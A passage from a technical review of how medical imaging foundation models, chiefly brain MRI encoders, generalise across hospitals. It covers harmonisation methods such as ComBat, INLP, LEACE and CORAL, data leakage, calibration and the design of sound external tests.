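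The mammography results also suggest that features can carry a visible dataset signal and still transfer. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) found that the features of another vision-language model, Mammo-CLIP, clustered tightly by dataset. Mammo-CLIP still ranked fourth of the 15 encoders on BI-RADS in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

### Pathology, where errors follow the hospital

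Pathologists stain slices of tissue before they scan them, and the stain varies between laboratories. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 image patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres and ran them through ten foundation models. For each patch i they found the 50 nearest neighbours j in the embedding space and calculated

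$$R=\frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ from the same centre}}$$

A robustness index above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than a centre. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. The index probably understates the differences between models, because each slide supplied ten patches. Neighbours from the same slide share both the cancer type and the centre, which pulls every score towards 1.

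de Jong and colleagues then examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the commonest cancer type among its neighbours. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The classifier was largely matching laboratories instead of cancers.

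A nearest-neighbour classifier is sensitive to differences between centres because distance depends on every direction in the embedding, while a linear probe can ignore the directions that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that a logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of their centre. This is weak evidence that the centre caused the regression's errors too, because an ambiguous patch would be difficult for both methods. All five centres supplied both training and test patches, so the study shows how a classifier can fail but doesn't measure how much accuracy it loses at a new centre.

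Neither de Jong and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues measured whether class directions agree between datasets, so it is unknown whether Luu and Tuchinov's explanation holds outside brain MRI. There is more evidence for the role of broad training data. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the pathology test to 20 models and 34 centres and found robustness deficits in every model. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best, as did vision-language models, according to an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness.

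Specialised pretraining can help in pathology. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared 12 pathology foundation models with ordinary convolutional networks and found that the foundation models performed consistently better, both on images with simulated damage and on dissimilar data. Medium-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

All the transfer results above come from frozen encoders. Fine-tuning could change them, but Luu and Tuchinov did not test it. In pathology, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this kind of fine-tuning raised a later version of the robustness index by 0.05 to 0.37 for every model, and only slightly reduced how well the features grouped tissue of the same class. Most of the gain was in the models that started out least robust.

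## Does harmonisation repair the differences between sites?

Harmonisation methods adjust images, measurements or embeddings to remove differences between sites. They are good at hiding which scanner produced a scan, but there is much less evidence that they improve predictions at an unfamiliar hospital. For frozen brain MRI encoders, most results on this question are negative.

| Method | What it changes | What a new hospital must supply |
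|---|---|---|
| Standard preprocessing | Brightness, position and voxel size | Nothing beyond the scan |
| Image-to-image translation | The whole image | Usually nothing beyond the scan |
| Statistical adjustment (ComBat) | Each measurement separately | Scans of a group of local people |
| Correction of embeddings | The encoder's output | Nothing, a group of scans or paired scans, depending on the method |

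### What preprocessing leaves behind

Each preprocessing step makes scans more alike, and some also damage them. When Luu and colleagues corrected the bias field in T2 scans from BraTS-Africa, brightness variation relative to the mean fell from 0.207 to 0.163, with little change in the signal-to-noise ratio. Aligning a meningioma patient's scan to a standard brain enlarged the image volume by 27% and distorted it most near the lesion and the fluid spaces. They also interpolated a FLAIR scan from 13 slices to 64. The result looked smoother, but interpolation computes the extra slices from the original ones and can hide a small lesion.

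They then tested whether differences between datasets remained after the full pipeline of skull stripping, bias-field correction, alignment and brightness normalisation. They took T1 scans of 125 people from the NFBS dataset and 54 from IXI, and passed the middle slice of each through a network pretrained on natural photographs. Of the network's 1,024 features, 859 still differed significantly between the two datasets, even with a threshold adjusted for 1,024 tests.

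This is a small test, with one slice per person and different people in each dataset. Luu and colleagues do not report matching the groups by age or sex, so some of the differences may come from the brains themselves. But Glocker and colleagues did match their two groups in 2019, and their classifier could still identify which study a scan came from after similar preprocessing.

### Redrawing the image

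In image-to-image translation, a network redraws a scan as if another scanner had made it. *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* (Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva, 2026) uses one encoder to produce a code for the anatomy and another to produce a code for the style, which includes the scanner and site. A generator network then combines the two codes into an image.

Several training losses separate the two codes. The generator must reproduce the original scan from its own codes, and must also recover it after redrawing it in another scanner's style and back again. Another network is trained to predict the scanner from the anatomy code, while the anatomy encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. For a new scan, the user keeps the anatomy code and either picks the style of a known scanner or switches off all the scanner labels, which gives a neutral style.

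Caldera and colleagues trained the system on 655 scans of healthy people. They then trained new convolutional networks on the original or harmonised scans to predict age in ABIDE and to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in ADNI. IGUANe, STGAN and DISARM are earlier translation methods.

| Scans | Average age error (years) | Alzheimer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.08 | 0.857 |
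| IGUANe | 3.29 | 0.857 |
| STGAN | 3.19 | 0.875 |
| DISARM | 3.17 | 0.884 |
| Caldera and colleagues, neutral style | 2.81 | 0.899 |

After harmonisation, a classifier's balanced accuracy at identifying the scanner and site from seven possibilities fell from 0.92 to 0.61. Guessing would give 0.14, so much of the site signal remained.

These gains do not show that translation helps at a new hospital. Caldera and colleagues split the data by person, not by site, so the networks could have trained on scans from the hospitals that supplied the test scans. They also list no brightness normalisation among their preprocessing steps, so simple z-scoring might have achieved part of the improvement.

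Translation can also change the anatomy. Caldera and colleagues checked for this with the structural part of a standard image similarity index, which was 0.975 between a scan and its harmonised version and 0.680 between different people. Losing one small lesion would hardly change an average over a whole head.

### How ComBat works

ComBat adjusts numbers computed from the scans, such as hippocampal volume, without changing the images. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published it in 2007 to remove differences between laboratory batches in gene-activity data, and Fortin and colleagues later adapted it to brain imaging.

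For measurement g of person j at site i, the model is

$$y_{ijg}=\alpha_g+x_{ij}\beta_g+\sigma_g\left(\gamma_{ig}+\delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}\right)$$

α is the overall average, x holds the person's covariates (facts such as age and sex whose effects the user wants to keep), β holds the sizes of those effects, and σ is the usual spread between people. The site adds a shift γ and multiplies the spread by δ. The last term, ε, is how this person differs from others of the same age and sex.

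The program first estimates α, β and σ from all sites together and standardises every value:

$$z_{ijg}=\frac{y_{ijg}-\alpha_g-x_{ij}\beta_g}{\sigma_g}$$

The average of z at a site is the raw estimate of its shift, written as γ with a hat. With few people at the site, this estimate is noisy. ComBat therefore assumes that a scanner which raises most measurements probably raises this one too, and pulls the raw shift towards the site's average shift over all measurements:

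$$\gamma^*_{ig}=\frac{n_i\tau_i^2\,\hat\gamma_{ig}+\delta^{*2}_{ig}\,\bar\gamma_i}{n_i\tau_i^2+\delta^{*2}_{ig}}$$

The number of people at the site is n, and τ² measures how much the site's shifts vary from one measurement to another. The spread gets the same treatment:

$$\delta^{*2}_{ig}=\frac{\theta_i+\tfrac12\sum_j\left(z_{ijg}-\gamma^*_{ig}\right)^2}{\lambda_i+\tfrac{n_i}{2}-1}$$

where θ and λ summarise the spreads of all measurements at that site. Each formula needs the other's result, so the program alternates between them until the values settle. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the prior assumptions (γ̄, τ², θ and λ) come from the data themselves. The corrected value is

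$$y^*_{ijg}=\alpha_g+x_{ij}\beta_g+\sigma_g\,\frac{z_{ijg}-\gamma^*_{ig}}{\delta^*_{ig}}$$

Suppose a hospital has scanned 12 people and its raw shift for hippocampal volume is 0.8 standard deviations. Its average shift over all measurements is 0.2, τ² is 0.12 and δ* is 1.2. Both weights in the formula for γ* are then 1.44, so the corrected shift is 0.5, halfway between 0.8 and 0.2. With 120 people it would be 0.75, because the hospital's own data would count for more.

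One of the 12 people is 70 years old and has a measured volume of 4.4 millilitres. The expected volume at that age is 3.8, and σ is 0.4.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise | (4.4 − 3.8) / 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Remove the site's shift | 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Remove the site's extra spread | 1.0 / 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Return to millilitres | 3.8 + 0.4 × 0.83 | 4.13 |

Keeping age as a covariate matters because hippocampi shrink with age. Without it, ComBat would mistake the smaller hippocampi at a hospital with older patients for a scanner effect and enlarge them.

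ComBat adjusts each measurement separately, so it cannot correct relationships between them. If two volumes rise together at one site but move in opposite directions at another, a classifier that combines them can still identify the site even when their averages and spreads match. A later version, CovBat, also adjusts these relationships.

### Two traps

The first problem arises when sites differ in diagnosis as well as scanner. Suppose hospital A scanned only healthy people, with an average hippocampal volume of 4.0 millilitres, and hospital B scanned only Alzheimer's patients, with an average of 3.4. The gap of 0.6 could come from the disease, the scanner or both. If the user leaves diagnosis out of the covariates, ComBat removes the whole gap, including any part caused by disease. If the user includes it, the model has no unique solution, because everyone at a given site has the same diagnosis.

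When the overlap is only partial, keeping diagnosis as a covariate can work for comparing groups in a research study. A hospital cannot use this approach to diagnose new patients, because ComBat would need each patient's diagnosis before the classifier could predict it.

*Accelerated grey matter degeneration in relapsing remitting multiple sclerosis* describes another workaround, which is to run ComBat separately on patients and healthy controls. This keeps disease effects out of the site estimates but can leave a scanner difference between the two groups.

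The second trap is that researchers often fit ComBat on a whole collection before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test scans help to set their own correction. A hospital outside the collection has no γ or δ and must first gather its own scans to estimate them. It needs scans from about 100 people to estimate a shift to within 0.2 standard deviations either way.

Those people also have to resemble the original group. Suppose the disease lowers hippocampal volume by one standard deviation, and 20% of the original group had it but 60% of the new hospital's patients do. The new hospital's average is then 0.4 standard deviations lower solely because more of its patients have the disease. ComBat without diagnosis as a covariate would treat this difference as a scanner effect and raise every patient's volume, so the patients would look healthier than they are.

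### ComBat on models of brain activity

Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to the embeddings of two functional MRI models, BrainLM and SwiFT. The table gives accuracies on ADHD-200, which has nine sites, for logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM). Only the SVM can use curved boundaries.

| Embedding and classifier | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
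|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, logistic regression | 94% | 27% | 65% | 65% |
| BrainLM, SVM | 90% | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| SwiFT, logistic regression | 89% | 31% | 70% | 60% |
| SwiFT, SVM | 85% | 52% | 68% | 66% |

After ComBat, logistic regression identified the site little or no better than always guessing the largest one, which would be right for 28% of people. The SVM still identified the site correctly about half the time or more. This is the expected result if ComBat aligned the features' averages and spreads but left the relationships between features unchanged.

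Tao and colleagues' conclusion that ComBat left diagnosis essentially unaffected holds for BrainLM but not for SwiFT, whose accuracy with logistic regression fell ten percentage points, to below the 64% that always answering "healthy" would achieve. Two of the nine sites scanned only healthy children, so a classifier that simply recognised the site and gave that site's more common diagnosis would reach 67%. SwiFT may have lost information about the site, real information about the disorder, or both.

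ComBat also removed most of the information about brain activity that a regression could recover from BrainLM's embeddings. The share of variation explained fell from 0.29 to 0.12 for regional signal strength and from 0.18 to almost zero for connectivity between networks. Tao and colleagues attribute the high values before correction to site differences. These results cannot show how much genuine signal ComBat removed along with those differences.

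### Erasing the site from structural embeddings

Four other methods work directly on the embeddings of a frozen encoder:

- **INLP** (iterative null-space projection) trains a linear classifier to recognise the site and deletes the directions it uses. It then trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats.
- **LEACE** calculates in one step the smallest change to the embeddings that stops any linear classifier from predicting the site.
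- **CORAL** gives each dataset the same average and covariance as the training data.
- **Adversarial training** passes the embeddings through a small network that learns to defeat a classifier of the site while keeping other information.

For a site classifier with a single weight vector w, one round of INLP changes an embedding e into

$$e'=e-\frac{w\cdot e}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

so that the classifier's score no longer depends on the scan.

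Rahbar applied INLP and ComBat to the last stage of a SwinUNETR encoder. The site score fell from 0.94 to 0.07 with INLP and to 0 with ComBat. Rahbar then trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the remaining site. For predicting sex, balanced accuracy was 0.58 without correction and rose, but not significantly, to 0.62 with ComBat and 0.63 with INLP.

For autism, ComBat did better than INLP because it kept diagnosis as a covariate. If ComBat used the held-out people's own diagnoses, a hospital could not reproduce the advantage.

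Rahbar attributes the lack of improvement to the embeddings containing little information about sex or autism. Luu and Tuchinov tested that explanation with a label that the features do encode, the MRI sequence. They tried all four methods on the eight sets of features from their main experiment, again holding out one dataset at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy on the held-out datasets for five of the eight feature sets.

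| Features | No correction | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained convolutional network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

None of the 32 combinations significantly improved the classifier, and seven made it significantly worse. Only INLP on BrainFM raised the score at all, by 0.02.

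LEACE and CORAL worked as designed. Among the seven neural networks, LEACE cut the accuracy of recognising the dataset from between 0.84 and 0.95 to between 0.03 and 0.26, and CORAL cut it to 0.11 or less. INLP and adversarial training left it at 0.67 or higher, so their results are weaker evidence of what full removal would do. Luu and Tuchinov had set INLP to discard any step that lowered sequence accuracy by more than five points, which often stopped it early.

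Removing the site information also removed some of the sequence information. Within the training datasets, accuracy at recognising the sequence fell by 0.14 to 0.24 after LEACE, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05. The direction that separates T1 from T2 differs between datasets, so the way the sequence is encoded is part of what identifies a dataset.

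CORAL fails because of the same disagreement. In the earlier example with two numbers, T1 and T2 scans differ in the first number at home and in the second number in the "turned" dataset. CORAL stretches or squeezes the turned dataset until its covariance matches the home dataset's, but it has no information showing that one direction should be rotated onto the other.

CORAL did better on sex prediction, where a constant shift between datasets explains part of the failure. It raised the score for the hand-designed image statistics from 0.51 to 0.65, the only significant gain, though subtracting each dataset's average had already raised it to 0.61. Scores for the untrained network (0.64 to 0.70) and BrainFM (0.65 to 0.69) also rose, but those changes could be due to chance. Like ComBat, CORAL needs a group of scans from the new hospital, but no labels.

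Results are more favourable in pathology. BIFOLD reports that corrections applied after training substantially reduced the risk of errors driven by the hospital, though they did not remove it.

### The cost for segmentation

Removing site information from an encoder's features can seriously damage segmentation. Rahbar trained a decoder on the frozen encoder to outline brain structures, using scans from two sites, and it reached a Dice score of 0.84 on four other sites. Removing the directions that encode site from the encoder's last stage had no effect, but removing them at all five stages cut the score to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83.

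The Dice score for cerebral white matter fell only from 0.89 to 0.79, but it dropped to 0.004 for the hippocampus and 0.03 for the putamen. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy.

The experiment probably overstates how much anatomical information harmonisation removed. The decoder was trained on the original features but tested on altered ones, so part of the drop may come from the mismatch. Retraining it on the harmonised features would show how much anatomy it could still recover. The random directions are also a weak control, because they probably carry much less of the features' variation than the directions that separate sites. Without harmonisation, the decoder scored 0.84 on unfamiliar sites, which suggests that this task did not need the correction. However, that score measures agreement with the program SynthSeg, not with hand-drawn outlines.

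### Learning the correction from paired scans

If the same person is scanned on two machines, the difference between the two embeddings cannot come from a different diagnosis, so paired scans avoid the first problem with ComBat. They also provide a target for each individual embedding, which CORAL lacks.

FEATMAP uses this idea. It learns a reusable transformation from one condition to another without retraining the encoder, according to *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment*, a University of Chicago page that offers the technology for licensing. The page reports that FEATMAP made embeddings more similar and improved later predictions across pathology scanners and across brain MRI field strengths. It gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

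Paired scans are scarce, which limits any method of this kind. A general linear map between two embeddings of 768 numbers has about 590,000 entries. Twenty volunteers can determine its behaviour along at most 20 directions, so the developer has to assume something about the rest, for instance that the map leaves them unchanged.

### Changing the training instead

Another option is to deal with scanner differences while training the network. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) uses the scan details that every MRI file records, such as TR, TE and the manufacturer. One network, MR-CLIP, learns to match each scan to a sentence listing these details. A second, DIST-CLIP, uses MR-CLIP's embeddings to split a scan into an anatomical map and a contrast code. Combining one scan's anatomy with another's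 contrast gives a harmonised image.

The contrast code seems to capture the acquisition. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026), which uses the same two networks, reports that the contrast embeddings cluster clearly by dataset and sequence.

When DIST-CLIP was used to harmonise scans of ON-Harmony's travelling volunteers, the accuracy of recognising the site fell from 0.79 to 0.42, while the average error in predicting age barely changed, from 8.80 to 8.89 years. Avci and colleagues take the stable error as a sign that the anatomy survived, but it is weak evidence because the age model had little accuracy to lose. The volunteers are 18 to 55 years old, and if their ages were spread evenly, guessing the middle of that range for everyone would give an average error of about 9.3 years.

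In the test closest to clinical use, an Alzheimer's classifier trained on Siemens scans from ADNI was applied to GE scans. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with the original images and 0.65 with the anatomical maps, a difference that could be due to chance. When training and test scans came from the same make of scanner, the maps gave a significant gain of about 12%. The larger gain without a change of scanner suggests that the maps help mainly by making the task easier in general, rather than by repairing a shift between scanners.

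The researchers also tested whether harmonisation preserves signs of disease. They trained a network to outline white matter lesions at one centre and ran it on scans from the others, before and after harmonisation. After harmonisation with a version of DIST-CLIP, the results were generally as good as with the original scans or better. After harmonisation with two earlier methods, HACA3 and TUMSyn, they were much worse than with the original scans for several pairs of centres.

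SynthSeg (Billot et al., 2023) handles variation in contrast by training on synthetic images, like BrainFM's, in which each brain structure has a random brightness. The images also have added blur, uneven brightness and thick slices, and the network learns to recover the map of structures from which each image was generated.

This approach suits segmentation, where the task is to outline the anatomy. It is less clearly suited to diagnosis, because some diseases appear mainly as a change in contrast, such as a tumour that takes up gadolinium. In the tests by Luu and Tuchinov, BrainFM had no clear advantage over an untrained network at identifying either the MRI sequence or the person's sex on new datasets.

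A third approach leaves the images alone and changes the loss. In Bhattacharya, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroRAD-FM*, the pretraining minimises the loss of the worst-off group of scans instead of the average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and L is the average loss in group g, so a small hospital counts as much as a large one if the network does badly on it. They added this to four self-supervised methods, and the embeddings clustered less by site. At Columbia University's medical centre, the average AUROC for six tumour markers rose from 0.656 to 0.676 and balanced accuracy from 0.744 to 0.785. These gains are modest, and they come from an analysis within one hospital.

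Developers can also apply a robustness loss later, when they train the classifier on frozen features. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) did this with eight pathology models and 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients. The classifiers became less sensitive to technical differences and more accurate. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on brain MRI encoders.

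### Calibration after harmonisation

None of these harmonisation studies reports calibration before and after the correction. Bhattacharya and colleagues call for calibration analyses in future work. In pathology, *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026) calls on developers to evaluate and improve calibration under realistic differences between scanners.

A linear classifier's log odds are w·e + b, where e is the embedding. If a correction gives every hospital the same average embedding, the average log odds will also be the same at every hospital. That is wrong if the condition is more common at one of them.

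The error could be large in the glioma collections, where the IDH mutation is present in 33% of tumours in EGD and 3.1% in UPENN-GBM. Suppose a classifier gives mutated tumours log odds that are on average 3 units higher than those of other tumours, and the scanners have no effect. The average log odds should then be 3 × (0.33 − 0.031), or about 0.9, lower in UPENN-GBM. Aligning the averages removes this difference and multiplies every UPENN-GBM patient's predicted odds of a mutation by about 2.5, adding to the overestimate that the change in prevalence already causes.

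The AUROC within UPENN-GBM would not change, so it would not reveal the damage. The same can happen with CORAL, or with ComBat when diagnosis is not a covariate.

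## What do the tests used so far leave out, and what would a sound test look like?

Studies other than those on harmonisation also leave out calibration. The table lists the tests that eleven of the main studies include in their principal results. A dash marks a missing test.

| Study | Unseen sites or datasets | Calibration | Uncertainty as a warning | Same brain, different images | Control without pretraining | Harmonisation |
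|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munk and colleagues (FOMO25) | Yes | – | – | – | Trained from scratch | – |
| Huang and colleagues (Neuro-JEPA) | Yes | – | – | – | Trained from scratch | – |
| Hollet and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Asare | Yes | Yes | Home data only | – | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues (BrainFedFM) | – | Yes | – | Simulated defects | Trained from scratch | – |
| Joham and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
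| Mielcarz and colleagues | – | – | – | Simulated defects | – | – |
| Navarro-González and colleagues | – | – | – | Travelling heads | – | – |
| Avci and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Travelling heads | – | Yes |
| Rahbar | Yes | – | – | – | Random weights | Yes |
| Luu and Tuchinov | Yes | – | Yes | – | Random weights | Yes |

FOMO25, the largest test on clinical scans, measured ranking, overlap and age error but not calibration. Only two studies, Hollet et al. and Asare, measured calibration on data from unfamiliar sources, and none of Asare's networks was specific to the brain. Neither travelling-heads study evaluated the probabilities of a finished disease classifier, and neither study with a random-weights control measured calibration.

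Some of the tests marked "Yes" have design faults that make models look better than they are, so filling in the dashes would not be enough.

### Copies and shared patients

Asare screened 7,216 public tumour images for copies before training on them. A program reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint of its coarse pattern and listed 8,922 pairs with nearly identical fingerprints. Different brain slices can share a fingerprint, so the program then compared the pixels and confirmed 5,786 pairs. Of the 1,600 test images, 569 had a near-copy in the training folder. Patient ID numbers were available for 305 test images from the Figshare collection, and 296 of these came from patients who also had training images.

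Only 773 test images had neither a copy nor a known shared patient in the training folder. The six networks were right on 90.3% to 91.7% of them, about four percentage points less than on the whole test set. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the filter also removed nearly all the Figshare images, on which the networks scored at least 98%, and kept more images from harder sources. The Figshare images may have been easy because the networks had trained on the same patients, but this comparison cannot show whether that is the reason.

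Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, ran a cleaner test on the original Figshare collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They trained four networks under two kinds of split. One kept all of a patient's slices in the same group, while the other divided the slices at random, with the same group sizes and mix of tumours.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, patients kept together | Balanced accuracy, slices mixed | ECE, patients kept together | ECE, slices mixed |
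|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 0.023 | 0.004 |

Mixing neighbouring slices between the training and test sets made the calibration error look four to nine times smaller. A network tends to be confident and correct about a slice when it has trained on the one next to it, so a tester who splits by slice could conclude that the probabilities need no correction. Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates in this collection, so removing copies would not have solved the problem.

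They also tried to isolate the cause by keeping the test slices fixed and varying whether the extra training slices came from the same patients or from others with the same tumour type. Only one of the five planned tests stayed significant after correction for multiple testing, so the size of the effect from patient overlap alone is uncertain. Still, keeping all of a patient's slices in the same split has no drawback.

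Separately published data can also contain copies, which made up 72% of BDNeuro-MRI. If Asare had left them in and MedSigLIP-448 had classified 99% of them correctly, its external accuracy would have been 93% instead of 78%, and its failure would have been easy to miss.

### Test scans in the pretraining data

A foundation model's pretraining data can also include its test scans. Pretraining uses no diagnoses, so the model cannot learn the answers this way, but its features may be better for those patients and scanners than for a new hospital.

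Developers rarely publish a full list of their pretraining scans, so a tester can exclude only the datasets that seem likely to overlap, as Luu and Tuchinov did with UPENN-GBM. Luu and Tuchinov also searched for the same person in different datasets by comparing nearest neighbours in four sets of features, and found no matches. Neither step can detect overlap with undisclosed pretraining scans.

The IDH benchmark may also include scans from the encoders' pretraining data, because all five of its collections are public and Hollet and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. Any overlap would have favoured the image encoders over TabPFN, which was trained on synthetic tables, so it cannot explain TabPFN's lead.

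The best protection against testing a model on scans it was pretrained on is a test set that has never been public, such as FOMO25's Danish scans. A hospital can get much the same protection by testing only on scans made after the developer finished pretraining.

### Diseases that come from one source

In Asare's test set, 391 of the 400 images without a tumour came from a collection called Br35H, which supplied 96 of the 1,200 tumour images. A network can therefore score well by recognising Br35H. Asare also blacked out the brain and trained linear classifiers on frozen features of the remaining image. The classifiers were right on 84% to 89% of test images, compared with 25% for guessing.

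The fine-tuned networks relied much less on the background. Removing it lowered their accuracy by about one point, and when they saw only the background, their accuracy was close to chance. But the source could still affect how the brain itself looks, and blacking out parts of the image does not test that.

This problem also affects measures of clinical usefulness. Asare calculated the net benefit of moving suspected tumours to the front of the reading queue, assuming 10% of patients have a tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the networks' net benefit was at least 0.0956, out of a maximum of 0.100. Asare treats this result as an upper bound because the near-perfect separation of scans with and without tumours comes partly from the source of the images.

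A test can reduce the problem by including patients with and without the disease from every hospital, in the proportions that the hospital sees. FOMO25's Danish infarct set came from several hospitals, but the organisers chose equal numbers of people with and without an infarct, so any calibration score from it would apply to a clinic where half the patients have had one.

### Too few sites

Testers often compare two models with a paired signed-rank test, which uses the difference between their scores at each site. If the models are equally good, each site is equally likely to favour either one. The most extreme result is that all K sites favour the same model, and its two-sided p-value is

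$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{2^{K}}$$

With five sites, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the difference. With ten sites, it is about 0.002. Luu and Tuchinov had ten sites and tried 32 combinations of correction method and encoder. A standard correction for 32 tests would raise the smallest possible p-value to 0.0625, so no combination could have reached the threshold.

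The same arithmetic applies to the number of people in travelling-heads studies. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) reports that harmonisation reduced how much brain volumes varied between scanners for five travelling volunteers, but that five were too few to show a significant difference between methods.

Testing more patients per site does not solve this. If a model works at all five sites tested, the share of similar hospitals where it would fail could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The limit is 26% with ten sites and 14% with 20. These limits assume that the tested sites resemble the hospitals that will use the model, and research centres that volunteer for a study may not.

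### Splitting the data

A sound test splits the data by patient rather than by scan, so that every slice and repeat visit from one person stays in the same group. It also holds out whole hospitals. For example, a developer with labelled scans from twelve hospitals could train the classifier on ten, use the eleventh to choose the learning rate, stopping point and temperature, and test on the twelfth. They would repeat this until every hospital had been the test site once.

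The eleventh hospital matters because settings chosen on familiar data may not suit new data, as Asare's temperatures did not.

The tester should also count scans that the model cannot process. Munk and colleagues gave a failed case the worst possible score. If a tester drops such cases instead, a model that crashes on unusual scans will look better than one that attempts them.

### Reporting each hospital

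Munk and colleagues report one pooled score for all the Danish hospitals, which could hide a hospital where the models failed. A sound report lists each hospital's result separately and includes the worst result as well as the average.

The worst result should be reported with an uncertainty interval, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below the true value. If a model's true AUROC is 0.79 at each of ten hospitals and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, the lowest estimate will be about 0.73 on average.

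A hospital that was not in the test needs to know how widely results vary between sites. If calibration intercepts follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation s, a 95% range for a new hospital is the average plus or minus about 3.0s when estimated from five sites, and 2.4s when estimated from ten. If s is 0.4 and there are ten sites, the range extends almost one unit either side of the average. The model could then overstate a patient's odds more than twofold at one hospital and understate them more than twofold at another.

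### How many local cases does recalibration need?

The tester should report calibration at each site before and after correction with local cases. The patients used for the correction must not be used to score it.

The smallest correction changes only the calibration intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Its standard error is about

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,v}}$$

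where n is the number of local patients and v is the average of p(1 − p) over their true risks p. The table applies this to an imagined infarct detector with an AUROC of 0.79, the best score in FOMO25, at a hospital where 20% of patients have an infarct. It assumes that the log odds are bell-shaped in both groups, which gives a v of 0.128. The last column gives the precision of the slope if the true slope is 1.

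| Local patients | With an infarct | Corrected risk for a patient whose true risk is 20% (95% range) | Estimated slope (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10% to 35% | 0.25 to 1.75 |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 30% | 0.47 to 1.53 |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 27% | 0.62 to 1.38 |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 25% | 0.73 to 1.27 |
| 800 | 160 | 17% to 23% | 0.81 to 1.19 |

Data from fifty patients are enough to correct a large error, such as odds that are four times too high, but not a small one. A reasonable rule for this example would be to adjust only the intercept with fewer than about 200 patients, and both the intercept and the slope with more. Rare conditions require more patients. If 3.1% of patients have the condition, v is at most 0.030, and it takes at least 850 patients to match the precision shown in the table for 200.

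### Coverage and referral

When a model can pass uncertain scans to a radiologist, the test results should include the share of scans passed on, the error rate among the rest and, for conformal sets, the coverage in each class. Asare measured the first two on familiar data. When the least confident 10% of images went to a human, the six networks were right on 97.0% to 98.5% of the rest.

This kind of result needs repeating at unseen hospitals, with the confidence threshold fixed beforehand. Asare removed a fixed share of the images, but a hospital would set a threshold. A threshold that refers 10% of scans at the hospital where it was set may refer almost none at a new site if the model is confidently wrong there, as MedSigLIP-448 was.

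Local calibration can improve coverage. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) worked with EEG recordings of seizures, where patients differ so much that standard conformal sets had poor coverage. Calibrating for each patient raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points, with sets of about the same size. A brain MRI model could more easily be calibrated for each scanner or sequence than for each patient.

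### Baselines and controls

A foundation model should be compared with the cheapest alternatives that could do the job:

- a program that gives everyone the local prevalence
- a regression on age and sex
- a classifier on simple image measurements, such as TabPFN with radiomics
- a plain network trained from scratch on the same labels

Rahbar's two controls repeat the test on a network with random weights and on the raw image. The first shows whether pretraining contributed anything, and the second shows whether the network itself did. Together they took only a few hours of GPU time.

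Each baseline also needs its own best settings. When Asare trained the network ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with MedSigLIP's batch size and brightness scaling, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.2%. MedSigLIP had a significant lead over it in that comparison, but not when the network's usual settings were used.

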